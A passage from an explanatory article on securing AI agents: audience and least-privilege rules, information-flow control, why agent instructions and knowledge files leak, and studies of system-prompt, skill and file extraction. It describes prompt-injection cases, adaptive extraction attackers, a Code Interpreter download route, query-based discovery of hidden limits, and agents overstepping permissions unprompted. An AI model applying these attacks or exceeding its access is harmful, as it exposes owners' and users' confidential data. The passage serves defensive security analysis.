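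The Cloud Security Alliance proposes a stricter rule, that an answer may use only what every reader is allowed to see. Before retrieving anything, the system identifies the readers and limits retrieval to the files they can all access, so the model never receives the rest.

Suppose Carla asks the personnel assistant how much of a raise Ben could expect. By the firm's access control lists, the rule gives these results:

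| Who will read the answer | Files the answer may use |
|---|---|
| Carla | Staff handbook, Ben's appraisal, pay guidelines, access register |
| Carla and Ben | Staff handbook, Ben's appraisal |
| Carla, Ben and Ana | Staff handbook |

In a chat with all three, the assistant could share little more than the handbook's information on raises, perhaps that they take effect in January. It would give the same answer if Ana had asked.

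Under Microsoft's procedure, the assistant would use Carla's rights to write a full answer from the appraisal and the guidelines, and show it only to her. She could then keep it to herself or post it for Ana and Ben. An assistant with inherited rights and no audience check would post it immediately.

Microsoft's procedure leaves Carla free to tell her colleagues what is in the files, as she already could by typing it into the chat herself. It also gives her the full answer, which under the stricter rule she could get only by asking again in private. But it relies on her to read the preview carefully, and she may not notice that one sentence about Ben's prospects comes from his appraisal. The stricter rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but the answers become less complete as the audience grows. In a channel for the whole company, an agent could use only files that every employee may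 read.

For appraisals and salaries, the stricter rule seems the better default, with a deliberate step required to share more. Neither method protects an answer from people who join the chat later and can read its history. Both also depend on correct permissions, so Carla's forgotten spreadsheet would pass either check.

The Cloud Security Alliance's example combines two faults. The finance chief's agent answers in a shared channel, and it uses the finance chief's login even though a junior analyst asked the question. Checking the analyst's own rights would have prevented the leak. The audience rule is needed when the finance chief asks. The article's writer works at Okta, which sells authorization software, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on who proposes it.

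### Rights that the task does not need

Planted instructions do more damage when an agent has rights its task doesn't require. The ServiceNow agent was supposed to handle one ticket, but it had an administrator's access to all of them.

Scott argues in the Help Net Security interview that companies should trust agents less than the people who use them, and shouldn't automatically give agents all of a user's access. He reasons that agents don't approach a task as a person would and may find routes that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. An employee with access to 10,000 files will open only a few, and would probably ask a colleague before obeying a strange instruction in a support ticket. Administrators who grant broad access rely on such habits, usually without thinking about it.

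The objection is that an agent with fewer rights is less useful, and that somebody has to decide what each task needs. Scott concedes that a security chief often can't judge whether particular data suits a particular job, and wants the data's owners to have a say. He suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate whether their system blocks an authorized agent's request for data that its task doesn't need, or only reports the request afterwards.

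ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes a feature of this kind. An administrator can give an agent a list of approved roles, and the agent then runs only with the roles on that list that its user also holds, which is the intersection rule. A workflow, its agents and their tools can each have a list, and no list can add a role that the user lacks.

A list that left out the administrator role should have stopped Now Assist agents from making the attacker an administrator. It might not have stopped the copying, because an agent that handles tickets may need to read and change them, and a role that allows this may cover every ticket in the system. The lists also stay the same from one request to the next, so they limit an agent to what its whole job requires, which is usually much more than its current task requires.

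*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAGENT, a research framework from January 2026 that focuses on the task itself. SEAGENT relies on a broad definition of privilege escalation as any action outside *T*_q, the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request *q*. An action includes the values the model fills in, and messages to other agents also count as actions.

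The trouble with this definition is that nobody has a list of *T*_q in advance, as the paper acknowledges. SEAGENT therefore doesn't try to compute it. It looks for suspicious movements of information instead:

1. Before use, someone labels each tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels record whether it reads, writes or executes something, how sensitive that is, and whether its results come from a trusted source.
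2. While the agent works, software outside the model draws a graph of where information has gone, for example from an email to the agent and then to a tool.
3. Before each tool call, the software compares the graph with a set of rules. If a rule matches, it blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

The researchers tested four rules. One blocks unverified outside information from triggering a tool that changes or executes something moderately or highly sensitive. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from being emailed. The remaining two block unverified databases and unverified agents from triggering any tool above the lowest sensitivity, even through a trusted agent. The rule on unverified agents stops the search agent from getting the front door unlocked.

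The researchers compared SEAGENT with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart from each other. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded in two standard collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo:

| Attack | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in a tool's results (InjecAgent) | 7% to 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted in retrieved documents (InjecAgent) | 50% to 80% | 3% to 55% | 0% |
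| AgentDojo, overall | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

SEAGENT also interfered little with legitimate work. In a separate test of everyday tasks, it wrongly blocked two, both using three or more tools. Comparing the graph with the rules took a few milliseconds.

The results are worse for multi-turn conversations. To keep planted text from affecting later requests, SEAGENT erases the agent's working memory after every turn, and a model then picks out the earlier entries that the next request needs. With this component on, 68% of tool calls were correct, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. The researchers call the difference modest, but for tasks that needed two tools, the share fell from 74% to 50%. Short tasks also took up to about three times as long.

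The agent may have escalated by SEAGENT's own definition even though 0% of attacks succeeded. SEAGENT allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying access by default. An agent that opens Ben's appraisal when he has asked only about parental leave would not trigger any of the four rules, although the action is outside *T*_q. SEAGENT's researchers also assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them to. That assumption looks too optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues found that agents often overstep without an attacker.

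The rules can't always distinguish an attack from a legitimate request either. The SEAGENT paper describes an attack that broke CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's sequence of steps before it reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's planted text replaced the ID, so the agent followed its planned steps but gave the wrong person access. If the message counts as unverified outside information, SEAGENT's first rule would block this attack. It would also block the homeowner's request when nobody had tampered with the message, because the ID takes the same path from the message to the lock.

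Much therefore depends on how sources are labelled. Both tasks that SEAGENT wrongly blocked involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions there that the rule would let through.

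## Why an agent's instructions and knowledge files become readable to its users

Without its guidelines tool, Carla's personnel assistant can't apply the pay guidelines when Ana asks about a raise. Carla still wants it to apply them without letting Ana read them. This is logically incompatible with the assistant inheriting its user's access rights, so better software won't make both possible.

### Three conditions that conflict

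Carla wants all of these to be true:

1. The agent has no rights that its user lacks.
2. The user may not read a certain file.
3. The agent reads that file while serving the user.

The conditions cannot all be true. To read the file while serving Ana, the agent needs the right to read it. The agent has no rights that Ana lacks, so she must have that right too, but she is not allowed to read the file.

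The only assumption in the proof is that nobody reads a file without a right to it. The proof still applies if someone copies the guidelines into the agent, because the copied text gives the agent more than Ana's rights, just as Carla's login would.

Carla therefore has to give something up:

| What Carla gives up | How | Result when Ana asks about a raise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no rights that Ana lacks | She gives the assistant its own right to the guidelines, or a copy | The model reads the guidelines and may repeat them |
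| Ana may not read the guidelines | She adds Ana to the access control list | Ana can open the file herself |
| The agent reads the guidelines while serving Ana | She keeps the file away from the model | The assistant can't apply the guidelines itself |

In the last case, a small separate program could check a proposed raise against the guidelines and return only "allowed" or "not allowed" to the assistant. This would move the extra authority from the assistant to the program, which would still need a right that Ana lacks. The change is worthwhile because ordinary code returns one of those two answers however Ana phrases her request.

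Carla can't choose the last option for the agent's instructions, because the model always has to read them. So either the users are allowed to read the instructions, or the agent has access to text that its users don't.

### Why an answer is as confidential as its sources

Access control determines whether the agent may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, therefore recommends adding information-flow control. This technique labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves through a system.

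*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that labels data with the set of people who may read it. A text derived from two documents may be read only by people who may read both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the staff handbook but only Carla may read the pay guidelines, a system that applied the scheme strictly would show an answer written from both only to Carla.

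The scheme treats the answer as if it could contain anything the model has read, because nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of the input affected the output. If Carla writes the secret guidelines into the system prompt, they are in the input for every question, so even an answer about office opening hours gets the label "Carla only". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also notes that labels can quickly become too restrictive when they pass through a model.

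Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that tracks labels in this way. They avoid the problem with instructions by assuming that system messages are public, although a builder can choose a different label. FIDES checks labels before tool calls but, by default, not before it answers the user. It is designed to stop outsiders from stealing the user's data, so it offers little help to a builder who wants to hide data from the user.

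Other designs do check whether the user may see data before showing it. *SPA* (2026) checks each item before displaying it and redacts those that fail. With such a system, Ana would get an answer about raises with the figure redacted.

Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. With this method, the assistant could answer the question about opening hours, since the guidelines don't affect that answer. The method would not help with the question about Ana's raise, because an accurate answer depends on the guidelines.

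In security research, declassification is a deliberate exception that releases selected information from a restricted source. Carla wants such an exception because she is happy for Ana to hear the verdict on a particular raise. But somebody has to specify what the model may release, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorizing such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge.

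### Loading the file under the platform's own right

The usual solution is for the platform that runs the agent to load the instructions or knowledge file with its own access right, while the user's rights govern everything else the agent opens. The compiler at Tymshare had a similar arrangement for its statistics file. The platform's right can be narrower than the compiler's licence and cover only one fixed file, like the capability Hardy proposed, so Ana can't use it to open Ben's appraisal.

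The comparison doesn't extend to the output users receive. The model uses the guidelines to write Ana's answer, but nothing in the statistics file affected a customer's output.

Letting people use something they can't read is an old goal. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described services provided as a program that a customer "can only call, but not read", such as one that runs test cases against a proprietary database. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own procedures can access its data, and other programs can call those procedures only at designated entry points.

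A protected subsystem can keep its data private because a programmer decides what each procedure returns. A procedure that returns the number of employees won't return their salaries, whatever the caller asks. A language model has no comparable limit because it can accept and return any text.

The builder can also check the answer before the user sees it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate call to a language model compares the proposed answer with the protected records and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It gives no explanation, because an explanation could disclose something about the records. Such a checker can recognise a paraphrase that pattern matching would miss. But because it is a language model, it can also make mistakes, and Ana can learn from seeing which answers it blocks.

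### The file, its wording and the rule it contains

How much this matters depends on what Carla is trying to hide. Suppose the pay guidelines say that a manager may offer a raise of up to 4% and needs Carla's approval for anything higher. She might want to protect any of these:

- **The file** is the document itself, which Ana could open, download or search, including any comments and old drafts in it.
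- **The wording** is the text of the document, which the model could quote or closely paraphrase.
- **The rule** is the 4% limit, which determines what the assistant should answer.

An access control list protects the file, and a check on the output gives some protection to the wording, but neither protects the rule itself. Ana can ask whether her manager could offer her 3% without Carla's approval, and then ask the same about 5%. If the assistant correctly answers yes to the first question and no to the second, without quoting the file, she learns that the limit is at least 3% and below 5%.

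OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns builders that people can almost certainly work out many of the restrictions in a system prompt by using the application and observing the results, even if the exact wording stays hidden. OWASP concludes that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control.

Costa and colleagues accept a related leak in FIDES. Their guarantee covers confidential data that flows directly into an output, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. They say that preventing such inferences too would essentially stop the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had used one that might read something secret.

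### Finding a hidden limit with 17 questions

A calculation shows how quickly a rule can leak. Suppose an approval agent accepts expense claims up to a hidden limit, which is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 100,000. It never reveals the limit, but it correctly answers whether it would approve a given amount. Ana can find the limit by asking each time about an amount in the middle of the remaining range. If the limit is $7,500, she starts like this:

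| Question | Would it approve this amount? | Answer | Possible limits | How many remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,001 | No | $1 to $50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | $25,001 | No | $1 to $25,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | $12,501 | No | $1 to $12,500 | 12,500 |
| 4 | $6,251 | Yes | $6,251 to $12,500 | 6,250 |
| 5 | $9,376 | No | $6,251 to $9,375 | 3,125 |

Each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, or as close to half as whole numbers allow. Seventeen answers are enough because they can distinguish 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possibilities. Sixteen can distinguish only 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so no method can guarantee finding the limit in fewer than 17 questions. In general, finding one of *N* possible limits takes at most log₂ *N* questions, rounded up, so widening the range to a million dollars adds only three questions.

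Ana would probably need fewer questions, because people tend to set round limits. If she guesses that the limit is a multiple of $500, only 200 candidates remain and eight questions are enough.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proves a more general bound. The number of questions needed to learn a secret rises with the secret's size in bits and falls with the number of bits each answer reveals. The hidden limit contains about 16.6 bits, and a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one. A more helpful agent reveals the limit in fewer answers. If it explains that a claim is $500 over the limit, Ana can work out the limit from that one answer.

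Limiting the number of questions helps somewhat. Lampson's 1971 paper includes an exercise in building a program that grades students' work and allows at most three tries. After three questions, Ana would still have 12,500 possible limits left. But with five questions a day, she would find the exact limit on the fourth day, and four colleagues who share their answers could find it in one day. Someone who only wants to know whether an $8,000 claim will pass needs just one question, and answering such questions is the agent's purpose.

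Limits on attempts work much better for passwords. A login program also leaks information whenever it rejects a wrong password, as Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*. But the rejection rules out only the password the person typed. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 209 billion combinations, so even three thousand failed attempts reveal almost nothing. The approval agent reveals far more because Ana also learns from each answer whether to go higher or lower.

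Another option is to make the answers less accurate. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes what Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, that overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy. A small random error is often tolerable in published statistics, but an approval agent with random errors would refuse some claims it should pay and have to explain those refusals to the claimants.

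The calculation also applies to FIDES, in which Costa and colleagues let a policy treat a yes-or-no value more leniently than free text because it can carry at most one bit. This is sensible for a single value, but 17 of them use up the whole limit, so a policy that releases one-bit answers about a secret also has to count them.

Most instructions are more complicated than a single number, which makes them harder to reconstruct. In *RevengeBench* (2026), twelve leading models tried to work out 75 hidden programs by watching them play games and designing opponents to test them. On a scale where random play scores 0% and an exact imitation scores 100%, the models' reconstructions scored between 34% and 72%. This is a substantial leak, though well short of a full copy. The reconstructions also helped models design strategies that beat the hidden programs.

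What an agent does may be much easier to infer than why it does it. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to infer the profiles of artificial agents from more than 1.5 million behaviour sequences. It identified their goals with 98% to 100% accuracy, but their belief systems with only 34%. By analogy, Ana could probably discover that the assistant discourages large raises, but not whether Carla wrote that instruction to save money or to keep pay fair.

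### Four agents with something to hide

Builders hide things for different reasons, and the distinction between file, wording and rule leads to different advice for each.

The easiest case to fix is an agent whose instructions contain a password for one of its tools. OWASP describes an attacker who obtains such instructions and uses the credentials elsewhere. As with tokens, the surrounding software can store the password and add it to tool calls without giving it to the model, and the agent works as well as before.

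Readable instructions are a harder problem for an approval agent whose thresholds should stay hidden. *Rovo Agents* (Praveen T K, 2026), a post on a forum for users of Atlassian's office software, describes a real agent whose instructions contained thresholds for assessing security vulnerabilities and rules for routing and approving requests. Everyone in the organisation needed to use the agent, and everyone who could use it could also read its instructions. Another user advised keeping the instructions generic and moving the decision to a hidden process behind the agent.

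That advice protects the file and the wording, but users can still find a numerical threshold by submitting requests, so the owner should consider what harm they could do once they know it. OWASP's example is a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer who learns it may try to persuade the model to ignore it. Knowing the limit doesn't help the customer exceed it if the bank's payment system enforces it. A customer could still split an $8,000 payment into two smaller ones, but a limit on the daily total blocks that even when everyone knows about it.

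An exam tutor's marking key needs to stay secret only until the exam is over. Suppose the exam has 20 questions with four options each. If the tutor tells students whether an answer is right, a student needs at most three tries to identify the correct option for any question. Limiting students to one try per question doesn't help much, because three classmates who each choose a different option can put together the full key. It is safer to give the tutor separate practice questions and load the key only after students have handed in their work. But a capable model can solve many exam questions without a key, so the tutor must also refuse to help with the live exam.

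An agent that reviews contracts may have access to a firm's negotiating position, for example that the firm asks to be paid within 30 days but will accept 60. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that without labels, nothing in an agent's memory separates one user's preferences from a playbook confidential to a group, so the playbook can leak from one session into another. The paper proposes labeling both the data and the channels through which the agent answers.

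Labels work well here because the reviewer's users are allowed to see the playbook. The firm's negotiators have to know about the 60 days, so Carla's colleagues in the legal department can give them access. The firm wants to keep the playbook secret from the other side, which sees the edited contract. The other side will notice if the firm deletes a 90-day term and leaves a 60-day one, as it would if a human lawyer had made the changes. The firm can still protect its reasons and the concessions it hasn't yet made, but it has to keep the playbook away from any text the model writes for the other side, especially since the other side's draft could contain a planted instruction to add the playbook as a comment.

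### The case for open instructions

When Ana uses an agent that inherits her access rights, its instructions determine what happens to her files and email account, so she has a claim to know what those instructions say. If Ben had added an instruction to copy appraisals to his own folder, Carla could have found it by reading the instructions before she next used the assistant. Readers can also correct innocent mistakes, such as an outdated figure for parental leave.

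The danger of a service working against its user is nearly as old as the idea of a program that nobody can read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes a service that passes a customer's data to the service's owner. A customer who gets wrong results has evidence of a fault, but a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign.

Few users will read several pages of instructions, and fewer will recognise a harmful line, so having a trusted reviewer read them for everyone is probably more reliable than hoping that a user looks. But a reviewer inside the firm may not share Ana's interests, and the firm can have the instructions reviewed and still let her read them.

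The other argument for openness is that secrecy is a weak safeguard. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, protection should depend on specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance (tutorial page reproduced in *Principles*, Levchenko, 2017). Many people can then examine the design without weakening it, including "any skeptical user" who wants to know whether the system is good enough for them. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it isn't realistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

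Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge in a footnote that not everyone accepts this principle, especially people used to military security. Most agree that a mechanism shouldn't rely on secrecy, but some would still keep its design secret because an attack then takes more effort and is more likely to be noticed. For example, someone who knows the approval agent's limit can submit one claim just below it. Without that knowledge, they would have to search for the limit, which may leave oddly precise questions in the log.

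The principle of open design applies to the mechanisms that protect information, and it explicitly allows for secret keys. A marking scheme or a negotiating position is information that needs protection, and publishing it would not make any mechanism stronger. Open design is therefore a good argument against hiding how an agent decides who may read what, but a much weaker one against hiding a confidential document that somebody has attached to the agent.

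### The case for secret instructions

Owners worry that people will game a rule once they know it. If employees learn that nobody examines claims below $7,500, some will submit claims for $7,499. The thresholds that Praveen T K wanted to hide could similarly help someone make a security flaw sound less serious.

The calculation with 17 questions weakens this argument, because the people most determined to game a rule are also the most likely to search for it. Secrecy then mainly hurts honest employees, who don't know why the agent refused their claims. It is often better to publish the limit and check a random sample of the claims below it. The firm can explain this method openly and keep only the selection secret. Because it draws a new sample each time, past answers won't help anyone predict which claims it will check next.

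A competitor could also quickly copy instructions that a builder may have spent months refining. Copying by colleagues also causes problems. Praveen T K reports that users duplicated the approval agent, changed parts of it and ran it under the same name, which made the original hard to identify. An altered copy might approve requests that the original would refuse.

Hiding the wording makes copying harder, since someone reconstructing the instructions from the agent's behaviour will probably get an incomplete version. This seems the best use of secrecy, because the builder loses little if it sometimes fails. But it doesn't solve the problem with the approval agent. If a copy can approve a request, the authority to approve comes from the agent's text, when it should come from a system that checks the agent's identity. One reply to the post suggested a policy on naming and copying agents, and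 questioned whether people who copy them irresponsibly should be allowed to create agents.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some material belongs to other people. A supplier may have given the firm its prices under a confidentiality agreement, or a knowledge file may contain a client's medical details. Carla can't settle the conflict by giving Ana access to such a file, because she has no right to share it.

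This is a good reason to keep the material from Ana, but it doesn't justify letting the model read that material while serving her. The supplier agreed to let certain people see its prices, and instructing the model not to repeat them is a poor substitute for that agreement. If Ana needs to know only whether the firm can afford an order, a program with access to the prices can return yes or no. Even then, somebody has to consider how much she could learn about the prices by asking about many orders.

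## How well models keep hidden instructions and files secret

Carla could leave the pay guidelines in the assistant's input and tell the model not to reveal them. This takes one sentence, and the assistant works as before. Researchers have tested this kind of secrecy on hundreds of models and thousands of published agents, and most of their headline leak rates are between 80% and 100%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers counted different things as leaks. Several of the newest models have also withheld a secret that older ones revealed.

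### What counts as a leak

| The researchers count a leak when | What this shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An exact secret code appears in an answer | The model broke its instruction at least once | Partial leaks don't count, and a meaningless code differs from real text |
| The recovered text resembles the hidden text | A user can get the approximate wording | The model may have invented some of it, and outsiders often can't check |
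| The user downloads the original file | A user can get the whole document | The fault may lie in the platform, however the model behaves |

A leaked code would only show Carla that a user can persuade the model to ignore an instruction. A close paraphrase would give Ana the wording of the guidelines, and a download would give her the file. None of these measures covers the rule itself.

### A random code in the system prompt

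Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it in any form. They took the models from OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one connection, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An extraction counted only if the exact code appeared in an answer.

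The attacker got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Excluding 17 models that were unavailable or couldn't take part in a text conversation, the success rate was 86%. In at least 268 of the successful cases, the attacker sent only one message in the conversation that revealed the code.

The other 50 models kept the code, and they include many of the strongest:

| Developer | Some models that revealed the code | Some models that did not |
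|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, all versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 |

This is the best evidence that models can resist extraction. After extracting the easier models' codes, the attacker held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the most resistant models, and extracted only one more code.

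Serpa and colleagues recorded each model's first failure and didn't repeat the test, so the results don't show how often any model leaks. A model that failed once might refuse the same request the next 99 times. The models that never failed withstood only one attacker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was not especially strong and revealed the code itself when tested. Counting only exact matches also makes some models look more secure than they are. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro is counted among the 50 that never failed, even though it leaked part of its code.

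The code also differs from anything Carla would want to hide, because the assistant can do all its work without it. But the assistant has to use the pay guidelines to answer Ana's question about a raise, which probably makes them harder to keep secret. On the other hand, a model might be less likely to reveal a patient's records than a random string with no stated purpose. Serpa and colleagues leave that question open.

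### Hidden instructions and skill files

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover real hidden instructions. They built an AI agent that chooses among 28 strategies, learns which ones work on a particular model and gets up to 20 attempts. In January 2026 it succeeded with all 41 commercial models they tested, and a single direct request was enough for 33 of them.

The researchers usually couldn't see the real instructions, so they counted an extraction as successful when different attempts produced similar text. By their own grading, only Grok gave the actual wording of its instructions. In 29% of cases the recovered text contained detailed rules, and in 68% it contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model with no hidden instructions could consistently describe itself that way. Consistent answers can also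 be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one.

Zheng and colleagues found that the agent's versions of hidden instructions matched the originals well where they could check. They compared the texts by their embeddings, with 1 as a perfect score. The agent's version of Grok's instructions scored 0.89 against the text that xAI had published, and its version of one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.94 against text recovered from the software itself. Outside the laboratory, public collections hold what are reportedly the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, extracted by outsiders.

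The largest tests used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions, files and tools and can publish in OpenAI's store. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested the 14,904 GPTs that still worked in a random sample from the store. The study used an automated tool to send them prepared requests and marked each GPT as vulnerable or not. Its summary gives a 92.2% rate of leaked instructions.

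That rate doesn't seem to come from all 14,904 GPTs. The counts for the separate categories add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 GPTs, or 92.9%, which is also the figure in the body of the paper. The total is smaller mainly because the researchers tested only 200 GPTs from each of two catch-all categories. A sample of 4,650 is still large, so this changes little. A bigger problem is that the study doesn't separate builders who asked for secrecy from those who didn't, since revealing instructions is not a failure of secrecy if the GPT was never told to hide them.

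Skill files may be more tempting to copy than a system prompt, because they contain a whole method for a job and some builders sell them. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed ten popular skills in the OpenCode agent and tried to get the full text of one of them from five models. They prepared 120 requests of 12 types, sent each up to three times and kept the most revealing answer.

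The simplest type of request produced the skill's complete text, word for word, in 48% of cases. The rate was 90% for GPT-5 and zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. But when another model judged how much of the skill each answer disclosed, DeepSeek's answers averaged 0.69 out of 1, so counting only exact copies would have made it look safe. In this part of the study, the skill was public and the models hadn't been told to hide it, so these figures don't measure how well models guard a skill.

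An agent can also give away a skill by accident. *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) began with a science agent that disclosed three program files and 2,768 characters of internal instructions when somebody asked it to reproduce its own results. The study then tested 40 skills on eight AI platforms for scientific research, and every platform leaked at least one.

Four platforms revealed all their tested skills after one direct request each. Another, Biomni, revealed none that way, so a single-request test would have rated it as secure. But an attacker allowed up to 20 rounds obtained all six of Biomni's skills, after 5.7 rounds on average.

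For the three closed-source platforms, Gui and colleagues relied on consistent answers and, where possible, on the agent's stated confidence. They later obtained the original skill texts for two of them. Scores based on the originals led to the same verdict in 73 of 84 comparisons, so the method is useful but makes mistakes. Many of the open-source platforms in the study ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also revealed its code to Serpa and colleagues' attacker, so the results don't show how well a more resistant model would protect a skill.

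### Knowledge files that the platform gave away

Biomni and another platform, SciencePal, displayed complete skill files on screen as the agent read them, so a user could copy the text even if the agent refused to disclose it. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a larger failure of this kind in custom GPTs.

They used records of 651,022 GPTs collected in July 2024, of which 154,870 had knowledge files. They then picked 450 GPTs with files at random and tried to download the originals as an ordinary user:

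| Code tool | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up original files | Files obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | 296 | 284 | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Disabled | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

The code tool, Code Interpreter, lets the model write and run programs in a separate work area, where OpenAI also placed the GPT's knowledge files. OpenAI's access rule let the builder download these files but blocked other users from doing so. The rule protected only the stored originals. Code Interpreter could read a file, so it could pass the contents to a user whom the platform had just refused a download.

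This is a confused deputy problem, much like the one with Hardy's compiler. The model contributed by doing what the user asked, and a more cautious model might have refused. But an access rule that applied to the contents wherever they were stored would have blocked the download even if the model complied.

Another leak came from the platform rather than the model. The platform sent the user's browser more than the page displayed, including the titles of knowledge files and, when the GPT searched its files, the text of the ones it retrieved. This exposed 55% of the knowledge files in the GPTs the researchers examined. Six builders had prevented the download by telling their GPTs not to disclose files, but the researchers could still read file contents this way. Turning off the code tool wouldn't have stopped the leak either.

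Asking a GPT about its files was less reliable. Some GPTs listed only part of what they had, and others invented files. When Shen and colleagues compared the titles in the answers with the real ones, the accuracy was 84% for GPTs with the code tool and 65% for those without. Earlier researchers had no such check and may have counted invented files as leaks. Hidden instructions are even harder to verify, and Shen and colleagues left them out of their study because they had nothing to compare the answers with.

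The files were often worth protecting. Of 566 PDFs the researchers obtained, 163 carried explicit copyright notices. The files included internal documents from a listed company and training material priced at more than $2,000.

Shen and colleagues reported the flaws to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. Their paper doesn't mention a fix, and its figures describe the platform in 2024. A builder who wants to keep a file secret in a custom GPT today would need to test whether an ordinary user can still get it.

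### Instructions to keep the material secret

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei et al., 2025) tested 10,000 custom GPTs and found that 98.8% revealed their instructions to at least one prepared request. The paper looked separately at GPTs whose instructions included some kind of defence, and 77.5% of these still leaked to the most basic attempts. Simple confidentiality statements were the least effective defence. GPTs did better when their instructions contained examples of suspicious requests and the exact refusal to give.

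Zheng and colleagues measured the effect more directly by writing the hidden instructions themselves. They tested four models with no defence, with a plain instruction not to reveal anything, and with a long description of known attacks and how to respond to them. These scores show how closely the recovered text resembled the original:

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of attacks |
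|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average score by 6.0% and the long description by 18.4%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the recovered text was slightly closer to the original with the plain instruction than without it, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Two documents on the same subject can score fairly high without sharing a single rule, so an average of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59% of the instructions leaked. It's also hard to tell how much useful detail remained.

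The same defence can work in one agent and fail in another. Shen and colleagues tested three secrecy instructions that real builders had used, each alone and with three different system prompts. One instruction protected every test file when used alone but none when combined with any of the system prompts. With the best instruction, which explicitly forbade downloads, one of the four files leaked under one system prompt and none leaked otherwise. Each combination had only four test files, so the leak rates are rough, but builders can't assume that an instruction copied from another agent will work in their own.

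Wang and colleagues found that secrecy instructions were much better at preventing exact copies than at keeping the content secret. A simple instruction reduced the rate at which plain requests produced the complete skill from 48% to 18%, but the average disclosure score fell only from 0.91 to 0.76. A more elaborate instruction, which also covered paraphrases and summaries, stopped every exact copy in the test, but parts of the content still leaked in reworded form.

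Gui and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive attackers. They added a confidentiality policy to OpenScience, one of the open-source platforms, telling the agent to check each answer before sending it and to refuse if it would disclose protected instructions. They then repeated four kinds of attack on six skills:

| Attack | Skills obtained without the policy | Skills obtained with the policy |
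|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 4 | 0 |
| One request built from fixed strategies | 3 | 0 |
| Up to 20 rounds, choosing from fixed strategies | 5 | 0 |
| Up to 20 rounds with SEEK | 5 | 1 |

SEEK is an attacking agent that remembers what earlier answers disclosed, even after starting a new conversation, and develops new strategies during the attack. The policy made extraction considerably harder, as SEEK needed 11 rounds to obtain the one skill, compared with a single round for its successes without the policy.

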